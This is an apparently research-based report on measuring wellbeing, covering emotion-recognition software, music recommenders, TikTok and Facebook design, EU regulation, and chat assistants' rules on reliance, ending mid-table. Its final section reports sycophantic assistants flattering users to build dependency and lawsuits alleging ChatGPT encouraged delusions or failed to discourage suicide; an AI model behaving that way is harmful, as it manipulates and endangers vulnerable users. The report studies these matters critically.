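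In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that researchers have long confused how people express emotions, how accurately others infer them and how others react to a face regardless of what the person feels. Advertising a product as "emotion recognition" when it relies on observers' labels repeats this confusion. Self-reports also have weaknesses, since people may not notice what they feel or have a word for it, but users can at least correct their own answers.

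### Autistic people and cultural differences

If observers supply the labels, people whose faces they misread will get less accurate labels. *Mismatching Expressions* (Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) used motion capture to compare how 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posed anger, happiness and sadness. Autistic participants relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows to show anger. Their smiles were less exaggerated and didn't "reach the eyes", and they tended to raise the upper lip more to show sadness. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for face shape and alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions).

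Software that learned to associate happiness with wrinkles around the eyes could therefore underestimate how happy an autistic user is. The study doesn't show how often this would happen, because the participants were posing and spontaneous expressions may differ. Developers would struggle to find out from existing data, because public datasets that include autistic people are practically non-existent, according to the systematic review *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024). Software that analyses other behaviour may make similar mistakes. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) cites work on hiring software that may treat a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence, and on voice analysis that may class autistic speech as "monotonous".

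Asking people how they feel avoids some of these errors, but not for everyone. Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, is common among autistic people. In Keating and colleagues' study, the autistic group averaged 62 on an alexithymia scale from 20 to 100, compared with 43 for the non-autistic group. If an app makes such users choose between "happy" and "sad", their answers may reveal little about how they feel, so it should also offer "I don't know".

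Cultures differ more in when people show facial expressions than in how they make them. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* and concluded that expressions are largely universal, with some cultural variation. Olympic athletes from different regions reacted similarly to winning and losing. But in an experiment with distressing films, Japanese students hid their negative feelings with a smile when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while American students didn't change their expressions. Software that equates smiles with happiness would have wrongly labelled the Japanese students as happy.

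### Sadness as a distance from the target

Even a perfect label wouldn't determine what the software should do next. Site and Lipping propose measuring people's body signals during leisure activities and say the measurements could be used to recommend activities. They write that wellbeing "depends on avoiding negative stimuli" and feeling good, and that their tool would help users see where their emotions deviate from "the normal range". But these activities include theatre and concerts, and a man who weeps at the end of *King Lear* would show a deviation even though he may have gone to the play wanting to be moved.

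An invented music recommender illustrates the effect of such a target. It describes a listener's state by valence and arousal, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and chooses the song it predicts will bring the listener closest to a target state. The listener is a woman whose father died last month, and her valence is −0.6 and her arousal −0.2. The table gives the straight-line distance from the state each song would produce to each of three possible targets: excitement (0.7, 0.7), calm (0.7, −0.7) and her current sadness, which she would like to stay with for a while.

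| Song | Predicted valence, arousal | Distance from excitement | Distance from calm | Distance from her present sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbeat pop song | −0.1, 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| Slow piano piece | −0.1, −0.5 | 1.44 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Song from the funeral | −0.7, −0.2 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 0.10 |

The song from the funeral comes last whether the target is excitement or calm. She starts 1.58 away from excitement and 1.39 away from calm, and the song would move her further from both, so the software would treat it as making things worse. If the software learned from the results, it would recommend such songs less and less. A target of maximum valence has the same effect, except that the pop song and the piano piece tie.

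The two scales also leave out what an emotion is about. Suppose a tenant is angry because his landlord has kept his deposit without a reason. The anger is unpleasant, but it fits the situation and may prompt him to complain. A recommender that plays soothing music until the feeling passes will record an improvement, even if he never gets his money back. A man angry about a football result could get the same scores, and he might be glad of the soothing music.

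### Why people choose sad music

Many people choose sad music and give reasons for it, even though a recommender's designers might argue that nobody really wants to be sad. Taruffi and Koelsch surveyed 772 people for *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness* (2014) and found that sad music evoked nostalgia more often than sadness. Respondents said that it helped them regulate their emotions, exercised their imagination, let them share in someone else's feelings, and let them experience sadness without its real-life consequences. The survey relied on self-reports, and people who like sad music may have been more willing to take part, but it suggests that a song's valence is a poor guide to what listeners get from it.

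Millgram and colleagues found in *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (2015) that depressed people chose sad music more often than other people did. One interpretation is that they were trying to stay sad, perhaps because sadness felt familiar. In *Why do depressed people prefer sad music?* (2020), Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked participants for their reasons. Depressed participants again preferred sad music, but tended to say it was calming or relaxing. A recommender that replaced sad music with upbeat songs might take away something they were using to feel better.

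Sad music doesn't help everyone. Garrido and Schubert reported in *Moody Melodies* (2015) that people prone to rumination (dwelling repeatedly on negative thoughts) were in a more depressed mood after listening to sad music they had picked themselves. Two people in the same mood can therefore choose the same song, and one may feel comforted while the other feels worse. To tell these cases apart, the software would need data on how each person usually feels afterwards.

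### The emotions people want to feel

Changing the target from excitement to calm reversed the ranking of the pop song and the piano piece, and people disagree about which of these states is better. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes *actual affect*, how people feel, from *ideal affect*, how they would like to feel. In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (2006), Tsai, Knutson and Fung found that European Americans valued excited states more than Hong Kong Chinese participants did, and valued calm states less. A wellbeing app that rewards high energy as well as pleasantness favours one of these preferences over the other, probably without its designers noticing.

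Cultures also differ in how much people want to avoid unpleasant feelings. In *Focusing on the Negative* (2014), Koopmann-Holm and Tsai compared American and German sympathy cards. The American cards had more positive and less negative content, and Americans wanted to avoid negative feelings more than Germans did. A recommender that steers a bereaved person towards cheerful songs takes a similar approach to the American cards, and many Germans and some Americans might find this tactless.

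These are differences between group averages, so they don't justify setting the target by nationality. A woman in Hong Kong may love excitement, and the bereaved woman may want calm on weekdays and her father's songs on Sunday. The research does show that "pleasant and energetic" is not a neutral default that everyone would choose.

### When raising mood is the right aim

Improving a user's mood can still be a legitimate aim. If a man asks for something to cheer him up before a job interview, he has chosen the goal himself, and a recommender that played sad music to avoid treating sadness as a problem would be useless to him. But his request applies only to that morning. If the system kept steering him away from sad songs for the next month, it would be relying on a wish he never expressed.

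The case for raising someone's mood without being asked is strongest when they are depressed. Depression can take away interest in things that would help, so a system that follows a depressed person's choices may keep them depressed. In behavioural activation, an established treatment, people plan worthwhile activities and do them even when they don't feel like it. An app that suggests a walk with a friend on a bad day uses the same idea, and its user may later be grateful.

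This argument depends on knowing that the person is depressed. A clinician considers how long the low mood has lasted, what else has changed and how well the person is coping, and a system can't establish any of these from a face or an evening's playlist. The argument also supports measuring success by recovery over weeks, which is the aim of behavioural activation. A plan that includes visiting a grave or having a difficult conversation may lower the person's mood that afternoon, so a system that scores each suggestion by the mood immediately afterwards would learn to leave those activities out.

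### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, mainly their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three problems in 2019. Employees also can't easily object to a camera that rates their enthusiasm. The preamble notes that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, so intrusive systems could lead to unfair treatment.

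In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said that the medical and safety exceptions don't cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems that look for burnout or depression among employees. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, heart rates and typing patterns. The ban therefore doesn't apply to software that infers an employee's mood only from the words of an email.

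A consumer recommender also falls outside the ban, because it operates in neither setting. If it uses a camera or heart-rate sensor to infer emotions, the Act classes it as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to inform the people it analyses. If it uses only listening history, it doesn't meet the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The ban also concerns how software detects feelings, not which feelings it then tries to change. An app could ask the bereaved woman to rate her mood each evening, record her answer correctly, and then try to raise her mood for the rest of the night.

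## Healthy use of social media: time limits, addiction and harmful content

A social media company can judge whether use is healthy without inferring anyone's emotions, because it knows how long people stay, how often they return and what they watch. Since the mid-2010s, campaigners, companies and regulators have used these measurements to set standards of good use. They disagree about the standards and about who has to change when someone doesn't meet them.

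### From time well spent to screen-time limits

"Time well spent" began as the slogan of a campaign that Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, helped to found. Harris argued that apps exploit psychological weaknesses to win attention, and should instead help people do what they picked up the phone to do. On this view, people use an app well when they use it deliberately, and designers are responsible for making that easy.

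Technology executives, including Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, later adopted the phrase. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, argue that it came to mean that users should protect themselves through self-control, which suited companies because platforms could avoid serious accountability and continue their profitable activity. Docherty and Biega add that many critics of the industry also end up telling people to take back control of their own use.

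In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations with friends and family, over passively watching videos or reading news. He expected people to spend less time on the site. The company had already made changes that cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each daily user. Facebook now treated interacting with other people as good use of the site, and took responsibility for encouraging it through ranking.

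Facebook's software could not measure whether a conversation was meaningful to the people in it, so engineers assigned points to different kinds of response. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), which drew on internal documents, a like earned one point and a significant comment earned 30. An exchange of insults about an election could therefore score far higher than a family photograph that a relative enjoyed without responding. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged and sensational in response to this scoring.

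Screen-time dashboards also became common in 2018, when Apple, Google, Facebook and Instagram all introduced tools that show people how long they spend on a device or app and let them set limits. With these tools, good use means staying under a time limit, and the user is responsible for doing so. TikTok has set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18 since 2023, but most teenagers can continue by entering a passcode. In TikTok's tests, the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on in 2024. TikTok chooses this limit and most teenagers can dismiss it in seconds, unlike the binding limits that people set for themselves in the experiment Brown cites.

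### Three accounts of wellbeing

Docherty and Biega argue that every standard of healthy use relies on some view of how people should live. They divide views of wellbeing into hedonic, eudaimonic and structural accounts, and point out that each leads to different measurements.

Hedonic accounts identify wellbeing with feeling good and not feeling bad. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about their moods and whether they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". Eudaimonic accounts, which go back to Aristotle, identify wellbeing with functioning well and developing one's capacities. Wellbeing in this sense is harder to measure, and one review that Docherty and Biega cite found 45 versions of the idea and 63 measures. Structural accounts focus on people's circumstances, including their income, housing, education and exposure to discrimination or pollution.

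If a cleaner watches TikTok for two hours after a night shift, researchers studying hedonic wellbeing would ask how she feels afterwards. Those studying eudaimonic wellbeing might ask whether the videos teach her anything or take time from something she would find more fulfilling. Researchers taking a structural approach would also ask about her hours, her pay and whether she can afford any other way to relax.

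The structural account mainly concerns what causes wellbeing rather than what wellbeing is, since Docherty and Biega say that circumstances contribute to wellbeing in both of the other senses. It still affects what a company notices. If the company records only the cleaner's two hours of viewing, they look like a personal habit, and a reminder to take a break looks reasonable.

Docherty and Biega also criticise the assumptions behind hedonic surveys. Some psychoanalysts doubt that people can report their feelings accurately. Treating wellbeing as each person's own happiness and responsibility also reflects a Western ideal of the individual, while more collectivist traditions give greater weight to duty and social harmony.

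### Engaged or addicted

Docherty and Biega test whether engagement can stand in for wellbeing by comparing it with a questionnaire on internet addiction. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kimberly Young adapted the questionnaire from one for gambling. It has eight questions, and a person who answers yes to at least five meets its criteria for addiction.

Platforms calculate the engagement metrics in this comparison from their logs. Some metrics, such as time spent, clicks, likes and comments, describe a single session. Others, such as how often someone returns, describe loyalty over a longer period. For each question, the table shows what Docherty and Biega would expect to see in these metrics if someone answered yes.

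| Question, in short | What the platform's metrics would show |
|---|---|
| Are you preoccupied with the internet? | Nothing |
| Do you need more and more time online to feel satisfied? | Rising use, with flat or falling satisfaction |
| Have you repeatedly failed to cut back? | Perhaps a long absence followed by heavy use |
| Are you restless or low when you try to cut back? | Nothing |
| Do you stay online longer than you intended? | Nothing reliable, since the platform rarely knows the intention |
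| Have you risked a relationship, job or education? | Nothing |
| Have you lied about how much you use it? | Nothing |
| Do you go online to escape problems or a bad mood? | Nothing, though music services may be able to guess at moods |

Six of the eight answers leave no reliable trace, so a person could meet the criteria for addiction and look like any other user. Someone who showed both visible patterns would still be three answers short of the criteria, and the patterns might have an innocent explanation. A long absence followed by heavy use could mean that someone tried to quit and failed, or that they travelled without a reliable connection.

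Platforms may also treat symptoms on the questionnaire as signs of success. One definition that Docherty and Biega quote links engagement with "wanting to use that service longer and more frequently". The conflict is even clearer in the User Engagement Scale, a questionnaire researchers use to measure how engaging a product is. Its short form, which O'Brien, Cairns and Hall published in 2018, includes the statements "I lost myself in this experience" and "I was absorbed in this experience", and another that the time "just slipped away".

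Suppose a woman opens an app, meaning to spend five minutes on it, and looks up an hour later. She could agree with all three statements, which would give the app a high engagement score. She would also have to answer yes to the addiction questionnaire's question about staying online longer than she intended. Neither answer shows whether the hour was good for her, which depends on whether she minds, what she had planned to do and how often this happens.

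Docherty and Biega conclude that the same pattern of use can accompany rising wellbeing in one person and falling wellbeing in another. To tell these cases apart, a platform would need an account of what wellbeing is and information about each user's intentions and background. Collecting that information could be very invasive, and they don't recommend it. They prefer designs that reduce harm, make explicit what counts as living well, and let people act on their own intentions. They also want designers to consider not building some products, and to consult users, although they worry that this consultation could burden people with yet another responsibility.

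This comparison is a thought experiment, and Docherty and Biega don't analyse any real logs. Addiction is also only one way an app can be bad for someone, so their argument is strongest against platforms that treat high engagement as proof that users are doing well.

Docherty and Biega draw the political conclusion that distress on social media often reflects poverty, discrimination and other inequalities, and that treating it as a failure of self-control hides these causes. This is a good reason not to blame the cleaner, but a company could use the same argument to excuse itself by saying that her real problem is her job. TikTok can still change what its app shows her when she gets home, even though it can't raise her wages. Docherty and Biega would presumably agree, since they regard platforms as part of the circumstances that affect people's lives.

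### Does time spent predict wellbeing?

Time on social media is a poor predictor of wellbeing on average. Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents for *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). They found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. A later study, *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other over time in early-to-middle adolescence?* (2025), followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester over three school years. It found no evidence that spending more time on social media led to more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later.

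In experiments, people who stopped using social media reported slightly better wellbeing. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which improved their reported wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.04 for people who left Instagram. These studies compare using a service with not using it, so they can't show whether a daily limit should be one hour or three. They also measure wellbeing by how people say they feel, which is closest to the hedonic account.

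A small average effect can hide large differences between people. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. After passively using social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and the rest showed little change. This casts doubt on Facebook's idea that taking part is healthy and watching is not. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but a single time limit would treat all three groups alike.

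A third of young people report stress, sadness or a sense of exclusion from using social media, according to the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU panel warns of shocking adolescent screen time habits, mental health risks* (2026). The same article reports a survey in which those who started using social media before the age of 10 spent 7.5 hours a day on screens at the weekend, compared with 5.7 hours for those who started after 14. The survey doesn't show that starting early caused the difference, since families that allow an early start may also be more relaxed about screens later.

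### Addictive design

If we can learn so little from the number of hours, a regulator might do better to look at how an app keeps people using it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, took this approach in *Addictive online design*, published on 11 November 2026. The report describes its subject as design "aimed at captivating attention and maximising user engagement". It examines the business model behind such design, its common features and how those features affect people psychologically. It also covers the possible risks to wellbeing and the evidence on which policies help, including where researchers disagree.

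This description concerns a design's purpose, so a feature can be "addictive" even if nobody is addicted to it. The word matters because it suggests a medical diagnosis. In *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, Flayelle et al. note that the international classification of diseases has recognised gaming disorder since 2019, while other online behaviours are only candidates. *Problematic internet use* (2026), which summarises a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, says that such use may affect more than 10% of people. Any such figure depends on where researchers draw the line between heavy use and a problem.

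The word has nevertheless entered proposed European legislation. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that two Commission proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a US think tank, objects that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction and confuses addiction with attention. It asks whether gripping books and television are also addictive if a feature counts as addictive because it leads to "excessive" use.

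ITIF is right that calling use "excessive" requires a standard, and that the standard will be a value judgement. But people can lose control of their time in a way that harms them even if psychiatrists don't recognise it as a disorder. Social media feeds also differ from novels, which end and don't change in response to what keeps someone reading. A better legal test is whether a feature makes it harder for people to stop when they want to. Researchers can investigate that by asking people what they intended and then changing the feature.

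The Commission had already applied the idea to TikTok in February 2026, when it issued preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission said features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless".

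The Commission also rejected the idea that users and parents could solve the problem themselves. It found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tool, according to TechCentral.ie, and added that parental controls demand time and skill from parents. It asked TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. This makes the company responsible, but still relies on a judgement about what counts as good use. EUbusiness reports that the Commission criticised TikTok for overlooking signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Night-time use is a fairly convincing warning sign for a thirteen-year-old with school in the morning, but less so for adults.

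### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued another set of preliminary findings, this time about what TikTok recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it says that the more someone interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. It argues that endless, repeated exposure to content about "sadness, isolation or body image" can be harmful, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

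The alleged mechanism is that the feed infers users' preferences from their behaviour. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), when users repeatedly watch or like such videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". Pressing "not interested" may not help, because the feed prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

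An invented formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a feed gives each video 4 points per minute of expected viewing, and takes off 2 points if the user has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. A girl who is worried about her weight has pressed the button on dieting videos, but still watches them for an average of 0.9 minutes. She watches cookery videos for 0.2 minutes. The next dieting video scores 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6 and the cookery video scores 0.8, so the feed shows her the dieting video. The button would change the order only if it took off more than 2.8 points. The company could also put the cookery video first by removing viewing time from the formula.

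TikTok already tries to break up such sequences, but the Commission considers its efforts inadequate. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports officials' view that dispersing similar videos is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. The investigators studied about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including ones from trends such as "SkinnyTok", and said these could look harmless individually but do damage through repetition.

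The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal and make its controls easier to find. Officials stressed that they were not asking TikTok to remove content. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings concern TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks, and have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

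TikTok denies the allegations, calling the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Outsiders can't yet judge who is right about the feed because officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

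### Amnesty's test accounts

For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and two technical partners ran more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts that simulated an interest in mental health were related to mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the proportion shown to accounts with no such interest. Researchers also ran one account by hand in each of Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, and rewatched videos about mental health. Within 20 minutes, such videos made up more than half of each feed.

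The French tests described at the start of this report used three accounts registered as 13-year-olds, two girls and a boy, which researchers also operated by hand. Sad videos appeared in the feeds within five minutes, before the accounts had signalled any interest. Researchers then watched these videos, and within 15 to 20 minutes almost all the videos in the feeds were about mental health, up to half of them sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes. Dittmer (2026), an Amnesty researcher, says in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its guidelines and user tools.

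The comparison between accounts in the 2023 study is good evidence that the feed responds strongly to signs of interest in mental health. The tests can't show how many real teenagers have feeds like these, because few people watch every sad video and skip most others. The tests also measure what the software recommends, not how the recommendations affect anyone. Researchers also had to decide which videos were potentially harmful.

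### Repeated exposure and peer support

Evidence of harm is stronger for some kinds of content than others. In *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (2019), Arendt, Scherr and Romer surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were at greater risk of self-harm and suicidal thoughts by the second, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier risk. People who are already struggling may be more likely to look for such posts, and this adjustment may not fully correct for that. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary sad videos, which are central to the Commission's claim about repetition.

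TikTok may have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies use control groups to find out whether a protection works, but a medical trial would need participants' consent, and its organisers would stop it if the treatment proved clearly better. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random, publishing the comparison could do more to settle the argument about dispersal than further tests with fictional teenagers.

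Content about sad or distressing topics can also help people. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 21 American social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. One participant said that seeing a "heavy video" when she opened an app could affect her mood for the whole day. But participants didn't want to lose emotionally difficult material altogether, because reading or hearing about other people's specific experiences could make them feel less alone. They mainly wanted control over when they saw it.

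Many of their complaints match the Commission's. Participants said that feeds counted watching as approval even when they were angry or couldn't look away, and almost all found that the buttons for showing disinterest didn't work. They were less keen on reminders to take a break. One called these "very patronizing because it was from the platform", while another found similar messages from creators helpful. The workshops were small and included only adults who still used social media, so they can't show how common these views are or what would be best for a thirteen-year-old.

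There is experimental evidence that recovery stories can help. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation and help-seeking attitudes and intentions* (2022) combined eight randomised trials with 2,350 participants. Stories about people who had come through a suicidal crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among participants who were already vulnerable. A rule that limits every video about suicide would therefore limit some that may help the people it is meant to protect. Milton and colleagues also cite earlier research in which platforms' protective policies cut people off from supportive communities. There is much less evidence about mourning. A classifier that can distinguish a recovery story from a romanticised one may still class a daughter's video about her father's funeral as sadness.

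The Commission's remedies partly avoid this problem, because removing viewing time and respecting explicit choices would affect all topics alike. The woman whose father died last month could ask for videos about grief and keep receiving them. The girl who presses "not interested" on dieting videos would finally see fewer of them. But the remedies don't settle Stray and colleagues' case of a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos.

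## Chat assistants' written rules on reliance, distress and long-term interests

A chat assistant can tell a user that she ought to see more of her friends, whereas a feed can only show or withhold a video. Because the assistant composes a new reply each time, its makers can't express their view of what is good for her by weighting items. They write that view in prose, then train the assistant to follow it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published rules for how their assistants should treat users who are distressed or rely heavily on the assistant.

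### Why companies intervene

An assistant that agrees with its users has commercial appeal. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. People who chose it were more likely than others to say their choice understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say its advice was objective.

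Lawsuits push companies in the other direction. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed in US courts on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. They also allege that the company used flattery and imitated human emotion to build dependency. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents private plaintiffs, announced suits including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

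The courts have not yet tested these allegations, and it may be hard to prove that a conversation caused a death. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The prospect of such cases gives any company a strong reason to prevent the worst outcomes, but much less reason to find out what is best for an ordinary lonely user, because an unnecessary suggestion to call a helpline is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

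### From a written rule to a reply

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company uses written definitions to shape ChatGPT's behaviour. Staff first map the possible harms and write guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the desired and undesired responses to them. The taxonomies cover emotional reliance, suicide and self-harm, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. The one on reliance separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as when a user seems attached only to ChatGPT and neglects other people, obligations or their own wellbeing.

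More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed by writing ideal responses, rating or analysing the models' responses, or giving general advice. OpenAI then trained the model further and measured whether its replies had moved closer to the taxonomies. The company had already made an important value judgement before this work began, when it put reliance on the same list as psychosis and suicide.

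OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that this was 1.2 million people at the time. The estimate is uncertain because software that looks for something so rare will also flag many harmless conversations.

The company measured the effect of its October 2025 update on emotional reliance in three ways.

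| What OpenAI measured | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated undesired responses in real use | About 80% fewer | GPT-5 as of August 2025 |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations | 42% fewer undesired responses | GPT-4o, an older model |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations | 97% compliant, up from 50% | The previous version of GPT-5 |

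### What "97% compliant" measures

The 97% is the share of replies that OpenAI's automated grader scored as following the taxonomy. It doesn't measure how many users the replies helped or how many clinicians would approve of them. OpenAI found that, across the three areas, clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

If 97% of clinicians approved of each reply, two clinicians chosen at random would disagree on roughly 6% of replies (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). OpenAI's clinicians disagreed on 23% to 29%, about as much as an 85% approval rate would produce (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%). The comparison is rough because the clinicians also rated replies from older models and may have agreed more about the newest ones.

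The score therefore mostly measures how consistently the model follows OpenAI's standard. The company can use a sudden fall as a warning that something has gone wrong. But OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. If a taxonomy wrongly treated any fondness for chatbots as a danger sign, a model that lectured all such users would score very well.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. The group Common Sense Media tested it by its own standard, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). One rule forbids this version to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that OpenAI withholds such protections from adults because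 the harm is profitable. Adults have a stronger claim than teenagers to choose a companion that pretends to feel affection, but this doesn't obviously justify making it the default.

### "More than real people"

OpenAI illustrates its rule on reliance with a user who tells ChatGPT they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the model reply, the assistant thanks the user and says it is there to add to the good things people provide, not to replace them. It says that people can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that go beyond words on a screen, and that the user deserves "connection with others too". It ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier or better.

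This reply treats an assistant as a supplement to human relationships, never a substitute. It also treats human company as good for people whatever they prefer, which is close to an objective list theory of wellbeing. The user's remark expresses a preference but doesn't show that they have neglected anyone, since someone who eats with their family every evening may still prefer to discuss chess openings with an assistant.

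Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, objects to the closing question because asking someone what they like about the assistant seems an odd way to start making them less dependent on it. But the question may be the most useful part of the reply, because people who rely on the assistant for different reasons need different advice. One user might answer that colleagues mock his stammer, and another that nobody else is awake when she finishes work.

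Some evidence supports the supplement view. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they would want in a personal situation, and the participants valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. In a separate three-week experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant or used no assistant. Those with the affirming assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent about as much time with other people.

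The experiment found a small difference between two kinds of assistant, so it supports avoiding flattery more than it supports telling users to see their friends. It also didn't test OpenAI's reply. Someone who hears that they deserve human connection may call a friend, or may feel judged and stop mentioning the subject.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, without people reading them. A language model answered questions such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small group did so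 in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this small group, which a rule on reliance is meant to help.

The other study was a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which each combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice).

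The table shows the estimated differences at the end of the study, after adjusting for people's starting scores and how long they used the chatbot each day. All the differences are very small relative to the scales, which run from 1 to 4 for loneliness and from 1 to 5 for the other two measures.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
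| Expressive voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

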